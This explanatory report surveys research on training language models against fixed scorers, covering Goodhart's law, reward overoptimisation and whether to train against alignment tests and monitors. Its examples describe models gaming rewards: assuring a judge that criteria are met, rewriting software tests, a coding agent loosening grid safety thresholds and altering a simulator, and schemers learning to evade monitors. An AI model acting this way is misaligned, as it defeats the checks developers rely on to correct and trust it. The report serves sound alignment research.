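# Training a model against a fixed alignment scorer: checking the score against human judgement and detecting when the model learns the scorer instead of the goal

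## What a fixed scorer is and what it stands in for

Large language models acquire most of their abilities by predicting text, and developers then train them further to make them useful and safe. In one stage of this further training, called reinforcement learning from feedback, the model answers many prompts, a procedure grades each answer, and an algorithm changes the model's parameters to make answers like the highly graded ones more likely. In the best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the grades come from a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that RLHF arose mainly for problems whose goals are hard to specify.

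The scorer is the grading procedure. A scorer is fixed if its weights, instructions and test questions stay the same for the whole training run. The model being trained is called the policy because, mathematically, it is a rule that assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

### From the goal to the score

Suppose a developer wants a model to answer medical questions well, meaning that its answers are correct, complete, safe and usable by the person asking. This is the intended goal, and it cannot be measured directly. Human judgement of the goal is a physician's opinion of an answer, and physicians disagree and miss things. The scorer is a procedure that imitates or replaces the physician, such as a language model with a checklist. The score is the number the scorer gives to a particular answer, such as 0.7.

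These layers are easy to run together. The survey by Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, separates the ends of the chain by writing r* for the true objective and r̃ for the reward used in training. On their definition the reward is misspecified when r̃ ranks answers differently from r*. A scorer that gives every answer the same bonus therefore does no harm, whereas one that prefers the worse of two answers does. For LLM judges (language models with instructions to grade other models' outputs), *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) splits the score further:

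score = true reward + bias + noise

The bias term covers preferences unrelated to quality, such as for long answers or flattery. Averaging over many answers reduces the noise but not the bias. This matters when choosing between human and AI graders, since Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data has high noise and low bias, while AI feedback has low noise and high bias.

Human judgement is also only a proxy for the goal. Lambert notes that RLHF assumes that what paid labellers reward in a controlled setting matches what users will later want. Labels described as human sometimes come from a model. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that people graded 15 of the 54 code directories in its code-quality benchmark. A model tuned to come within 0.3 of their scores on average graded the other 39, so agreement with most of the labels is agreement with that model.

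A score can also stay nearly level while the thing it stands for collapses. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), the share of one trained model's answers that were not valid code rose from 0.42% to 66.90%, while its score from an LLM judge fell by less than three points. The drop was small partly because the score counted a question as a success if the judge approved at least one of 32 answers, and about a third of the answers still parsed. The judge also approved many of the invalid answers.

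### Two meanings of "oracle"

Much of the literature uses "oracle" for one of these layers, but not always the same one. In some papers, the oracle is the signal that training optimises. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) uses "noisy" and "sloppy" oracles to mean unreliable checkers that determine the reward. Molecular design uses the term similarly. In *Oracle-Budgeted Molecular Optimization with Short-Term Graph Memory* (2026), the oracle is a resource-intensive function that rates candidate molecules, and the goal is to find molecules with higher ratings within a limited number of calls.

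Other papers use "oracle" to mean a stand-in for truth, against which they check the model and its scorer. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studies models that grade their own answers. Its oracle is GPT-5, and it defines the quality of those answers as the average reward GPT-5 would give them. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) uses a small set of trusted labels as the oracle to calibrate a judge, and each label costs sixteen times as much as a judge's score. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) uses "oracle" for the human labeller whom the learning algorithm consults.

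In this report, the *scorer* is the procedure whose score training optimises or developers track. A *reference measure* is more expensive but closer to the intended goal. It is used to check the scorer, and nobody optimises it. Many papers call it the "gold" reward.

A gold reward is still only a stand-in for the goal. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, train against one LLM judge and check the results with a panel of three stronger models from different families. They describe the panel as a stronger reference and explicitly not as ground truth, although its members agree with human medical and science graders about as well as such graders agree with each other. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, went further and defined the truth as the output of a large reward model, because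 a study with people would have needed too many labels. Their experiment can show how a smaller scorer diverges from a larger one, but it does not measure how far the larger one diverges from human judgement.

### Kinds of scorer

A *reward model* is a language model with an extra output that yields a single number for a prompt and an answer. Its training data are comparisons: a person sees two answers to the same prompt and picks one. Training then fits the numbers so that

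P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a lead of 2 points gives about 88%. Only differences count, so a score of 3 means nothing by itself. Wang and colleagues locate the weakness of reward models in this compression, since many people's varied and context-dependent values end up as one scalar. Whatever reliably won approval in the comparisons, such as an authoritative tone, can end up in the score.

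An *LLM judge* needs no such training. Developers instruct an existing model to grade answers, often with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria specific to the prompt. Mahmoud and colleagues have the judge decide whether the answer meets each criterion. The score is the weight of the desirable criteria met plus the weight of the undesirable ones avoided, divided by the total weight. For example, a rubric for a medical answer might have three criteria: it lists the symptoms that call for an ambulance (weight 5), it explains the likely cause (3), and it recommends a drug without any warning (−2). An answer that lists the symptoms, omits the cause and recommends no drug scores (5 + 2) / 10 = 0.7.

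A rubric makes grading easier to inspect but still requires judgement. Lambert reproduces one for a museum curator's request for five obscure ancient artefacts. Anybody can check whether the response lists exactly five, but another criterion, a sense of intrigue and mystery, is as much a matter of taste as the original question. With an LLM judge, the target becomes what Wang and colleagues describe as a compression of another model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots.

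A *benchmark suite* is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for turning the answers into a score. Researchers use such suites to track alignment as well as ability. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) bases its "misalignment score" on 44 prompts and a grading rubric, counting answers graded 4 or 5 as misaligned. The paper plots how misalignment emerges during training.

An *exact checker* is a program that tests an answer against a formal criterion, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or the rules of logic. Its score can match the goal exactly. In the clearest case, from *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026), the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and the proof checker is sound, meaning that it accepts only valid proofs. Passing the check is then the desired outcome. The paper calls this case exceptional, and small changes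 to the task can make the score differ from the goal. An answer key for a mathematics problem captures the goal if the developer wants only the right number, but not if the developer also wants valid reasoning, because a lucky guess earns the same reward. A program can pass every supplied test and still fail on an input that nobody tested. No one knows how to write an exact checker for the paper's other example, "drive safely and comfortably".

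### One training iteration

Most of the recent studies of scorers use an algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). Rad and colleagues describe one iteration as follows.

1. The policy writes a group of answers to the same prompt.
2. The scorer gives each answer a score.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the answer's *advantage*.
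4. The algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters so that answers with a positive advantage become more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, in proportion to its size.

Suppose the policy writes four answers and a checker passes one. The scores are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.25 and a standard deviation of about 0.43. The answer that passed gets an advantage of about +1.73, and each of the others gets about −0.58. If all four pass or all four fail, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the prompt. Older algorithms estimate the baseline with a separate model, the critic, which is typically as large as the policy. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) explains that GRPO needs no critic because it estimates the baseline from the group's scores.

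The update depends only on the scores and does not use the intended goal directly. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) observes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the checker accepts, including wrong answers.

After some number of iterations, developers measure the policy again, often using the score it was trained on to track progress from one checkpoint (a saved state of the model) to the next. This second use adds a requirement that the score keep its meaning while the policy is trained to raise it. *OR Else* (2026), which compares training algorithms against one frozen reward model, warns readers not to treat its final scores as the rate at which people would prefer the answers. Every 20 training steps, *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers to a separate set of prompts with both the judge used in training and a stronger judge from another model family.

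### How far the policy has moved

Developers also want to know how much training has changed the policy. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy. For each answer y, it compares the probability P(y) under the trained policy with the probability Q(y) under the starting one, and averages the logarithm of the ratio over the answers that the trained policy gives:

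KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(y) log [P(y) / Q(y)]

If the two policies behave identically, the result is zero. If the trained policy always gives an answer that the starting policy gave one time in a hundred, the result is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Researchers often call it "KL distance", though it is not a true distance because swapping P and Q generally changes the result.

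The standard RLHF objective also uses KL divergence to limit how far training moves the policy. The policy maximises its average score minus a constant, β, times its KL divergence from a reference policy (Gauthier, Bach and Jordan, 2026, *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*). A larger β keeps the policy closer to where it began.

Answers can be optimised against a scorer without training the model. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers, the scorer grades them, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. The model's parameters stay the same, but the selected answers are no longer typical of it. Gao and colleagues calculate the divergence between the selected answers and the policy's usual ones as log n − (n − 1)/n. This gives about 1.8 nats for 16 answers, 5.9 for 1,000 and 10 for 60,000, the largest number they tried. Pressure on the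 scorer therefore grows slowly with n, which makes best-of-n convenient for studying how selection by score changes answers.

### Why developers keep the scorer fixed

The first reason to use a fixed scorer is cost. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on 12,519 medical prompts and went through them five times, producing more than 60,000 groups of answers, and each answer needed a verdict on every criterion in its rubric. Physicians could not grade at that volume. Mahmoud and colleagues also cite price as one reason weak, cheap LLM judges remain a common choice. Updating a scorer during the run would bring back some of the expense, because it requires fresh labels on the policy's new answers.

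A fixed scorer also keeps scores comparable across iterations. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (Pu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the criteria change along with the model, a higher score may reflect a change in what the score measures. This can happen without the developer intending it. If a developer calls a judge by its product name without pinning the version, the supplier may update the judge and change how it scores. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), an audit of language models as essay graders, treats instability between versions of a judge as a separate problem, alongside severity and reliability.

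The third reason is reproducibility, which requires specifying exactly what stays fixed. *TenetBench* (2026), a Russian test of language models against professional codes of ethics, defines a judge as a model together with its prompt template and its list of declared fields. It froze all of these before the main run and collected human labels only afterwards, so that the labels could not influence the judge. The paper acknowledges that if the frozen prompt is wrong, the error stays until the end. The only safeguard beforehand was a trial on eleven constructed cases with known verdicts.

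Scores can vary even when everything is frozen. *Phantom Gains* (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on the same mathematics problems and found that 7.5% of the verdicts flipped. Much of this came from the way the hardware handles many requests at once. In a separate comparison, processing the requests one at a time cut the flip rate from 8% to 2%. A small rise in the score between two iterations may therefore be noise.

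The larger difficulty is that the scorer stays the same while the optimiser trains the model to score higher. The economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in the 1970s, observed that a pattern in past statistics tends to break down under pressure, once somebody tries to use it for control. The popular version of Goodhart's law, which Lambert quotes beside the original, is that a measure stops being a good one as soon as people make it their target. In machine learning, the pressure comes from the optimiser, and the pattern is the correlation between high scores and good answers that made the scorer worth using. Past a certain point, the scorer's score keeps rising while the reference measure falls, which Gao and colleagues call overoptimisation.

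## Why optimising a score separates it from the goal

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimisation can break the statistical link between a measure and the goal it is meant to track: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. A language model trained against a fixed scorer can run into all four, often at the same time.

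### Random error in the score

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise alone. If an LLM judge's scores are right on average but vary randomly around each answer's true quality, the highest-scoring answers score well partly because they are good and partly by luck.

Write V for an answer's true value, X for the scorer's error and U = V + X for the score. Let V and X be independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variances σ_V² and σ_X². If the score is u and the true value is v, the error must be u − v, so the probability density of V given the score is proportional to

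exp(−v² / 2σ_V²) · exp(−(u − v)² / 2σ_X²)

Completing the square in v gives a normal density whose mean is

E[V | U = u] = u · σ_V² / (σ_V² + σ_X²)

When the true values and the errors have equal variance, half of any score gain is expected to be true gain, so a 3-point score gain yields an expected true gain of 1.5 points. If the error variance is three times the true variance, the expected true gain falls to 0.75 points.

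The fraction is always positive, so the expected true value keeps rising with the score, however strong the selection. Garrabrant's post *Goodhart Taxonomy* concludes that a developer who faces only this problem should still pick the highest-scoring option, but expect less from it than the score suggests. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls this the easiest form of Goodhart's law to beat, because Bayes' rule supplies the correction. Independent normal noise can therefore explain why true value lags behind the score, but a fall in true value must have another cause.

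### Changing the sign instead of the quality

If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may use length as a sign of quality, even though length does not make an answer better. Gao and colleagues use this example for causal Goodhart, in which raising the measure has no effect on the goal.

How much harm this does depends on how the developer uses the score. Manheim and Garrabrant apply the causal type only to interventions, not to selection among existing cases. Best-of-n sampling only selects among answers the policy would have written anyway, and the longer ones are still more informative on average. Reinforcement learning can change length itself, and if the policy learns to restate its points, extra length no longer indicates extra information.

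In adversarial Goodhart, an agent with a different goal manipulates the measure. A policy might add a note assuring the judge that the answer meets every criterion, or rewrite the software tests that determine its reward. Manheim and Garrabrant's closest case is the "cobra effect", named after a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In that case, the incentive gives people their reason to manipulate the measure. In 2022 Gao and colleagues considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned that their results might not hold for stronger ones. Wang and colleagues now list judge manipulation and test rewriting among typical patterns of reward hacking. The causal and adversarial types are hard to tell apart in training, because reinforcement makes any text that raises the score more common, whether or not the model represents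 the judge as something to fool.

### Answers unlike those the scorer learned from

In extremal Goodhart, optimisation moves the answers into a region where the usual relationship between score and quality no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. The scorer may be a simplification that was accurate enough for ordinary answers, as a straight line can fit a short stretch of a curve. Or the relationship itself may change beyond some point.

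A reward model might be trained on comparisons between answers with at most five bullet points, in which people usually preferred the more structured answer. A policy trained against it may learn to write answers with forty bullet points. Nobody compared such answers, so their scores are extrapolations. *Embedded Agency* notes that this kind of failure is harder to anticipate than the regressional kind because behaviour can change sharply as optimisation increases.

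*Goodhart Taxonomy* gives a mathematical example in which choosing the highest-scoring answer from more and more samples makes true value rise and then fall. Each answer is a point, with its score on one axis and its true value on the other. The points form a correlated normal cloud, but only those inside a large circle around the average are possible. The highest-scoring answer of a few dozen will probably have high true value as well. With enough samples, however, the limit on what is possible determines which answer scores highest, rather than the correlation. That answer lies close to the point on the circle where the score is greatest, and the true value there is only average.

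This mechanism fits fixed reward models well. They are trained on comparisons between an earlier set of answers, but the answers they score keep changing as the model being optimised trains. An LLM judge has no such set of comparisons, so it is harder to tell when the answers have become unlike its training data. The mechanism does not affect a sound proof checker, which applies the same valid rules to every proof.

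### Qualities the scorer leaves out

A scorer can also be accurate about everything it measures and still omit something that matters. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an agent whose objective includes only some of them. Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes. The paper proves that if optimisation settles at some state, every omitted attribute has reached its lowest possible value, because otherwise the agent could raise its objective by giving up more of that attribute.

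They illustrate the model with a recommender system. The designer values ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being equally, and the squares of the four amounts can add up to at most 100. The objective includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose the system starts with amounts of 1, 1, 7 and 7, and no amount can go below zero:

| Stage | Revenue and engagement | Diversity and well-being | Objective | Total utility |
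|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total utility peaks midway and ends below its starting level.

The theorem requires two more conditions for the loss to become arbitrarily large. At least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough, and the feasible states above any given level of utility must form a compact set. Loosely, the second condition means that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

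Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model fits a real scorer best when improving the scored qualities comes at the expense of the omitted ones. It may fit a rubric that omits candour about uncertainty, since an answer of limited length that covers every criterion has less room for caveats. It fits poorly when the omitted quality helps with the scored ones, as careful reasoning often helps with correctness. There is also a limit to how bad a chat answer can be, whereas an agent with access to files or money can do more damage. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that, near the starting state, an objective made up of the attributes the person currently cares about most does raise total utility, as long as the agent wastes no resources. This is consistent with the early gains from training on an incomplete score.

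### Rare answers with enormous errors

The KL penalty in RLHF is meant to limit these failures by keeping the policy close to where it started. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that it cannot do this if the scorer's error is heavy-tailed. In a heavy-tailed distribution, the probability of exceeding t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t, so extreme values are more likely than in a normal distribution.

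Their proof constructs a policy that exploits this. Start from the original policy and raise the total probability of answers with errors above t to c/t, keeping everything else in proportion. These answers have errors of at least t, so the average score rises by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about

(c/t) · log[(c/t) / P(X > t)]

With c = 10 and a heavy tail, P(X > t) = 1/t³, the divergence is about 0.16 nats at t = 1,000 and 0.0025 nats at t = 100,000. With a light tail, P(X > t) = e^(−t), it is about 10 nats at both values of t. So when the error is heavy-tailed, a policy can reach any average score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy. It does this by writing ordinary answers nearly all the time and occasionally one that the scorer greatly overrates. Its true value stays close to that of the starting policy, provided true value is light-tailed.

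El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak Goodhart's law, under which excessive optimisation is useless, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They prove that the tail of the distribution of the discrepancy between measure and goal determines which law applies.

This result from Kwa and colleagues assumes that scores depend only on the finished text, which is normal in RLHF, and that errors have no practical upper limit, which is less common. It does not require error and true value to be independent. A rubric score between 0 and 1 cannot have a heavy tail. GRPO also blunts outliers by dividing by the group's standard deviation, so a single high score among equal lower ones gets the same advantage whether it leads by one point or by a thousand. The theorem shows only that such policies exist. Kwa and colleagues think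 ordinary training would more likely increase both the score and the KL divergence.

Reward models produce unbounded scores, so Kwa and colleagues examined some open ones. The scores that the reward model Starling 7B-alpha gave to 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat looked approximately normal, and hence light-tailed. An adversarial search found strings with higher scores, but Llama was extremely unlikely to write them. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would diverge from Llama by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of average reward.

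Light-tailed error makes the KL penalty more useful, but it is not enough to prevent overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that ever stricter selection by score raises expected true value without limit if true value has no upper bound, the error is independent of true value, and the error's tail is thinner than any exponential. Gao and colleagues still observed overoptimisation. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that independence fails, because whatever inflates the score also tends to make answers worse. They add that a stronger search might still uncover heavy tails, or that the reward models Gao and colleagues used might have had them.

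Optimising a score can still separate it from the goal when the scorer's error averages zero at every level of true value. Suppose the scorer makes large errors on middling answers and none on very good or very bad ones. Most answers with extremely high scores are then middling ones with large positive errors, and the expected true value stays bounded however strict the selection.

### Why an unhackable proxy is so hard to find

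Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked which proxies would be safe under any amount of optimisation. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) < J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's expected reward. If no such pair exists, the proxy is unhackable, and a higher score can never mean a lower true reward.

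In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom is unhackable if the robot never acts at random. If it can act at random, the proxy ranks cleaning only the attic half the time, with a proxy score and true value of 0.5, above always cleaning only the kitchen, with a proxy score of 0 and a true value of 1.

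The failure is general. Skalse and colleagues prove that if policies can vary freely, an unhackable proxy must either be constant or rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The argument is simplest for policies that can choose at random between two others:

1. Suppose the proxy and the true reward are unhackable and neither is constant. Take a policy that is best on both measures and one that is worst on both.
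2. Mix them by following the best policy with probability λ and the worst one otherwise. Any other policy π then equals one mixture on the proxy, at λ = α, and one on the true reward, at λ = β.
3. If α and β differ, the mixture halfway between them beats π on one measure and loses to it on the other, so the pair is hackable after all.
4. Therefore α equals β for every policy, and the two measures give the same ranking.

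The theorem is suggestive for actual language models but does not strictly apply to them. Its general version requires a set of policies that can vary in every direction, and even a model with billions of parameters cannot adjust the probability of every possible text independently. Skalse and colleagues show that some infinite sets without this freedom allow a useful unhackable proxy and others do not. Finite sets of policies always allow one, provided that the vectors recording how often each policy takes each action in each state do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds this condition as a correction. Even when a safe proxy exists, a developer still has to find a way to build it.

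Even the definition's inventors call it arguably too strict. It counts a behaviour with a low score and high true value as evidence of hackability, even if training would never find that behaviour. They stress that a hackable proxy is far from certain to be hacked. In *Correlated Proxies* (2024), Laidlaw and colleagues call the requirement "clearly too restrictive". They argue that a better definition would specify what makes a proxy reasonable and how poor the true reward must be before the result counts as hacking. As Kwa and colleagues describe it, the remedy Laidlaw's group proposes is to limit changes in how often the policy visits each state, instead of changes in its action probabilities. Kwa and colleagues reply that, with heavy-tailed errors, a KL penalty on visit frequencies has the same weakness as one on action probabilities.

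*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition to only two policies, a reference policy and the one that maximises the repaired proxy, and proves that the proxy is not hackable for that pair. This is closer to what a developer needs to know, which is whether training has made the model worse than the reference. The proof does not rule out that an earlier checkpoint was better than the final one.

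### The geometry of a rise and fall

The true reward can rise and then fall during optimisation even without noise, unfamiliar answers or extreme errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski et al., 2023) explains this by representing each policy as a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. The possible policies form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. The proxy and the true reward each increase in a fixed direction across it. If these directions are less than 90 degrees apart, moving in the proxy's direction at first raises both. When the policy reaches a face of the polytope, it has to move along that face to keep raising the proxy, and the true reward may fall in that new direction.

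A policy with three kinds of answer is enough to show the effect:

| Kind of answer | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Evasive | 0 | 0 |
| Thorough | 0.8 | 1 |
| Padded | 1 | 0.4 |

Suppose the policy starts by giving each kind of answer a third of the time, for an average score of 0.60 and an average true value of 0.47. The score rises fastest if the policy replaces evasive answers with both other kinds. When no evasive answers remain, the score is 0.91 and the true value is 0.67. The policy can then raise the score only by replacing thorough answers with padded ones, which takes the score to 1 but lowers the true value to 0.40, below where it began. The scorer overrated padded answers from the start, but the harm didn't show while replacing evasive answers was still raising the true value.

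Karwowski and colleagues tested how common the pattern is in small simulated environments, such as grid worlds, with randomly drawn rewards. True reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of their experiments, and did so less often when the proxy and the true reward pointed in similar directions. That percentage depends on how they drew the rewards, so it is not an estimate of the rate for language models. The linear structure does apply to language models, because a policy's average score is always a weighted average of the scores of its answers. It is less certain whether training follows anything like the steepest route.

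### Agents judged by outcomes

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) examines when a flawed objective leads to disaster rather than just disappointing results. It studies consequentialist objectives, which reward outcomes however the agent achieves them. In one example, a coding agent maintains the software for a power grid and earns reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable agent loosens the safety thresholds to prevent them and modifies the simulator to pass the tests, which risks a catastrophic blackout. An agent that acts at random would probably do little harm.

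They define a catastrophe as performance below a threshold that lies between the value of uninformed behaviour and the much lower value of competently pursuing an arbitrary objective. To stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry a minimum amount of information about the true reward:

information ≥ D / p

Here p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about a particular outcome, averaged over possible environments, for whichever outcome has the highest average. D is a KL divergence that grows as the gap widens between the threshold and the value of pursuing an arbitrary objective. If the threshold is about 0.5 and that value is about 0.01, D is 2.3 bits. If p is one in a million, the proxy then needs at least 2.3 million bits, while a comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit. Marklund and colleagues expect far larger requirements in realistic settings. They accept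 that a designer can usually patch a particular failure once it is identified, but argue that there are too many possible failures to exclude in advance.

The theorem assumes that the agent optimises the proxy perfectly and that the value of one outcome reveals nothing about the value of another. The second assumption is clearly too strong, because real scorers generalise. Marklund and colleagues partly relax it by grouping outcomes with the same value. They argue that p stays tiny because similar outcomes are about equally hard to attain. This is the weakest step in applying the theorem, because if a group is broad enough to include one easily reached outcome, its p is close to 1 and the requirement shrinks to D. The same happens when a model answers a given prompt, since it can write any text. The result is therefore more relevant to long-running agents than to chat answers.

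Even under these assumptions, a poor proxy has some use. Marklund and colleagues prove that, however few bits the designer can convey, some proxy and some limited amount of optimisation do better than uninformed behaviour, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. They call this Goldilocks' Law. The proof shows that such an amount of optimisation exists, but not how to find it for a particular scorer.

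## Choosing which measures to train on and which to hold back

A limited amount of optimisation against a flawed score can help, but a developer needs another measure to tell when further optimisation has stopped helping. Most developers have several imperfect ones, such as benchmarks, LLM judges, simulated conversations meant to provoke bad behaviour, and classifiers applied to a model's internal activity. They can train on each of these or hold it back as a test.

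### Filtering models with a test or training them on it

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott that these two uses have very different results. (CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers.) Suppose a developer has a list of training ideas, and 10% of the resulting models are aligned. An alignment test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones.

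In the first use, the developer trains a model with a randomly chosen idea, runs the test at the end, discards the model if it fails, and starts again. For 1,000 such models, the expected numbers are:

| | Aligned | Misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Pass | 90 | 90 |
| Fail | 10 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Half of the models that pass are aligned, so passing the test raises the chance that a model is aligned from 10% to 50%. Only 18% of models pass, so the developer should expect to train five or six to get one that passes.

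In the second use, the developer adds a penalty for failing the test to the training objective. MacDermott assumes that the test is easy to get around, because any misaligned model that fails has parameters very close to those of a misaligned model that passes. A small adjustment then removes the penalty without making the model aligned. If training does this to all 810 misaligned models that would have failed, and also adjusts the 10 aligned models that would have failed so that they pass, all 1,000 models pass. Since 100 of them are aligned, the chance that a passing model is aligned is back to 10%.

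MacDermott presents this 10% as likely rather than proven, because it depends on the path training takes. If the nearest passing model is sometimes aligned, the penalty helps somewhat.

The 50% follows exactly from Bayes' rule only if each model is an independent draw. Training ideas from one research community probably share assumptions. In the extreme case, there is a 10% chance that every idea on the list works and a 90% chance that none does. Misaligned models pass one time in ten, so a developer who keeps drawing will eventually get a pass either way. If we ignore how many models failed first, the passing model has a 10% chance of being aligned, the same as without the test. If we count the failures, the chance is still 50% when the first model passes, but it falls to 10% when the first pass comes on the second draw and about 1% when it comes on the third.

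MacDermott also concedes that filtering achieves little if aligned models are rare and the test is weak. Suppose 1% of models are aligned, and aligned models are only twice as likely as misaligned ones to pass the test. Passing then raises the odds that a model is aligned from 1 to 99 to 2 to 99, a chance of about 2%. Several weak tests could make up for this if their errors were independent. Passing seven such tests would raise the odds to 128 to 99, a chance of 56%.

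### When training on a measure helps

Nearly every training objective includes some measure of alignment. RLHF rewards answers that people or judges approve of, and even pretraining text contains examples of good and bad conduct. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* quotes Neel Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, who argues that all alignment training puts optimisation pressure on some proxy. The developer must therefore choose which measures to train on.

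Bayes' rule shows what is at stake:

odds of alignment after a pass = odds before the test × P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)

Training on a measure can change both factors on the right. It tends to push the last ratio towards 1, because misaligned models learn to pass too. But it may also raise the odds before the test. If training raised the share of aligned models from 10% to 60% and left the test useless, a passing model would have a 60% chance of being aligned, compared with 50% from filtering. The developer would also need one training run instead of five or six, which matters if each run is very expensive.

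Whether a measure can raise the base rate this much depends on the measure and on when the developer uses it. Early in training, a model may be too weak to pass a test without having the quality being tested, but later it may be able to fake that quality easily. Training on a bad measure can also lower the base rate. For example, a penalty for admitting mistakes most heavily penalizes honest models that still make mistakes.

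If the developer can do a few training runs just for testing, a good held-out test can also show which training ideas work, so that later runs are more likely to produce an aligned model. Using the test only to accept or reject models discards that information.

### The debate about monitors

The dispute is sharpest over monitors, which are models or classifiers that look for misconduct in a model's outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. A monitor that detects when a model deceives its developers is an obvious measure to train on, but the model may learn to avoid detection instead of becoming honest.

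*When should we train against a scheming monitor* (2026) gives a condition under which the trade is worthwhile. Scheming here means pursuing unwanted aims while hiding them. The post divides the models that training might produce into aligned models, weak schemers that the monitor catches, and strong schemers that it misses. Suppose their probabilities are 30%, 60% and 10%. If training eliminates the weak schemers and changes nothing else, the other two groups keep their 3-to-1 ratio, so the probability of an aligned model rises to 75% and the probability of a strong schemer, the outcome the developer most fears, rises to 25%.

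To keep strong schemers at 10%, the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers must rise from 3 to 9. The post calls the factor by which training multiplies this ratio R, and shows that the risk of a strong schemer does not increase if

R ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer) / P(aligned)

In the example, this requires R to be at least 3. The required R rises as the monitor catches more of the candidate models, because there are then more weak schemers that training could turn into strong ones. The post advises against training in its example because there is little evidence that training generalises that well.

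The condition concerns only strong schemers. A developer who considers even a weak schemer catastrophic might accept the rise to 25% to get the rise to 75%. R is also very hard to estimate. The post suggests training against some monitors and evaluating with others whose errors are unrelated, but a commenter replies that developers do not yet have enough of these. The commenter recommends keeping monitors as far from training as possible, because training against a monitor makes it useless for measurement. Another commenter disagrees for cases where the misconduct is frequent and each instance does little harm, because developers learn little from watching the same failure recur.

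*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively favours training on some measures, perhaps many, and holding others back. It cites experiments in which models trained against sufficiently accurate or varied monitors became more honest instead of more evasive. *The Most Forbidden Technique is not always forbidden* (2026) also argues that blanket objections to training on model internals are overblown.

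The opposing view goes back at least to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote in 2022 that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly optimises for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect. Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, similarly worries that strong optimisation against a fixed judge will find ways to fool it, while weak optimisation may not be enough to counter the model's drift during long training on other tasks. Bronson Schoen argues that it is essential to keep a detector outside training, and expects laboratories to assume that a useful method is harmless until somebody shows otherwise. Nanda replies that there are many different internal measures, so losing one need not mean losing them all.

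Experiments support part of each position. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* that a monitor's accuracy before training poorly predicted how well it worked as a training signal. Simulated monitors that made random mistakes did at least as well as real monitors of similar or higher accuracy. Random mistakes have no pattern for the policy to learn, so the kind of mistakes a monitor makes can matter more than how often it makes them. With better design, monitors also reduced reward hacking in two further settings.

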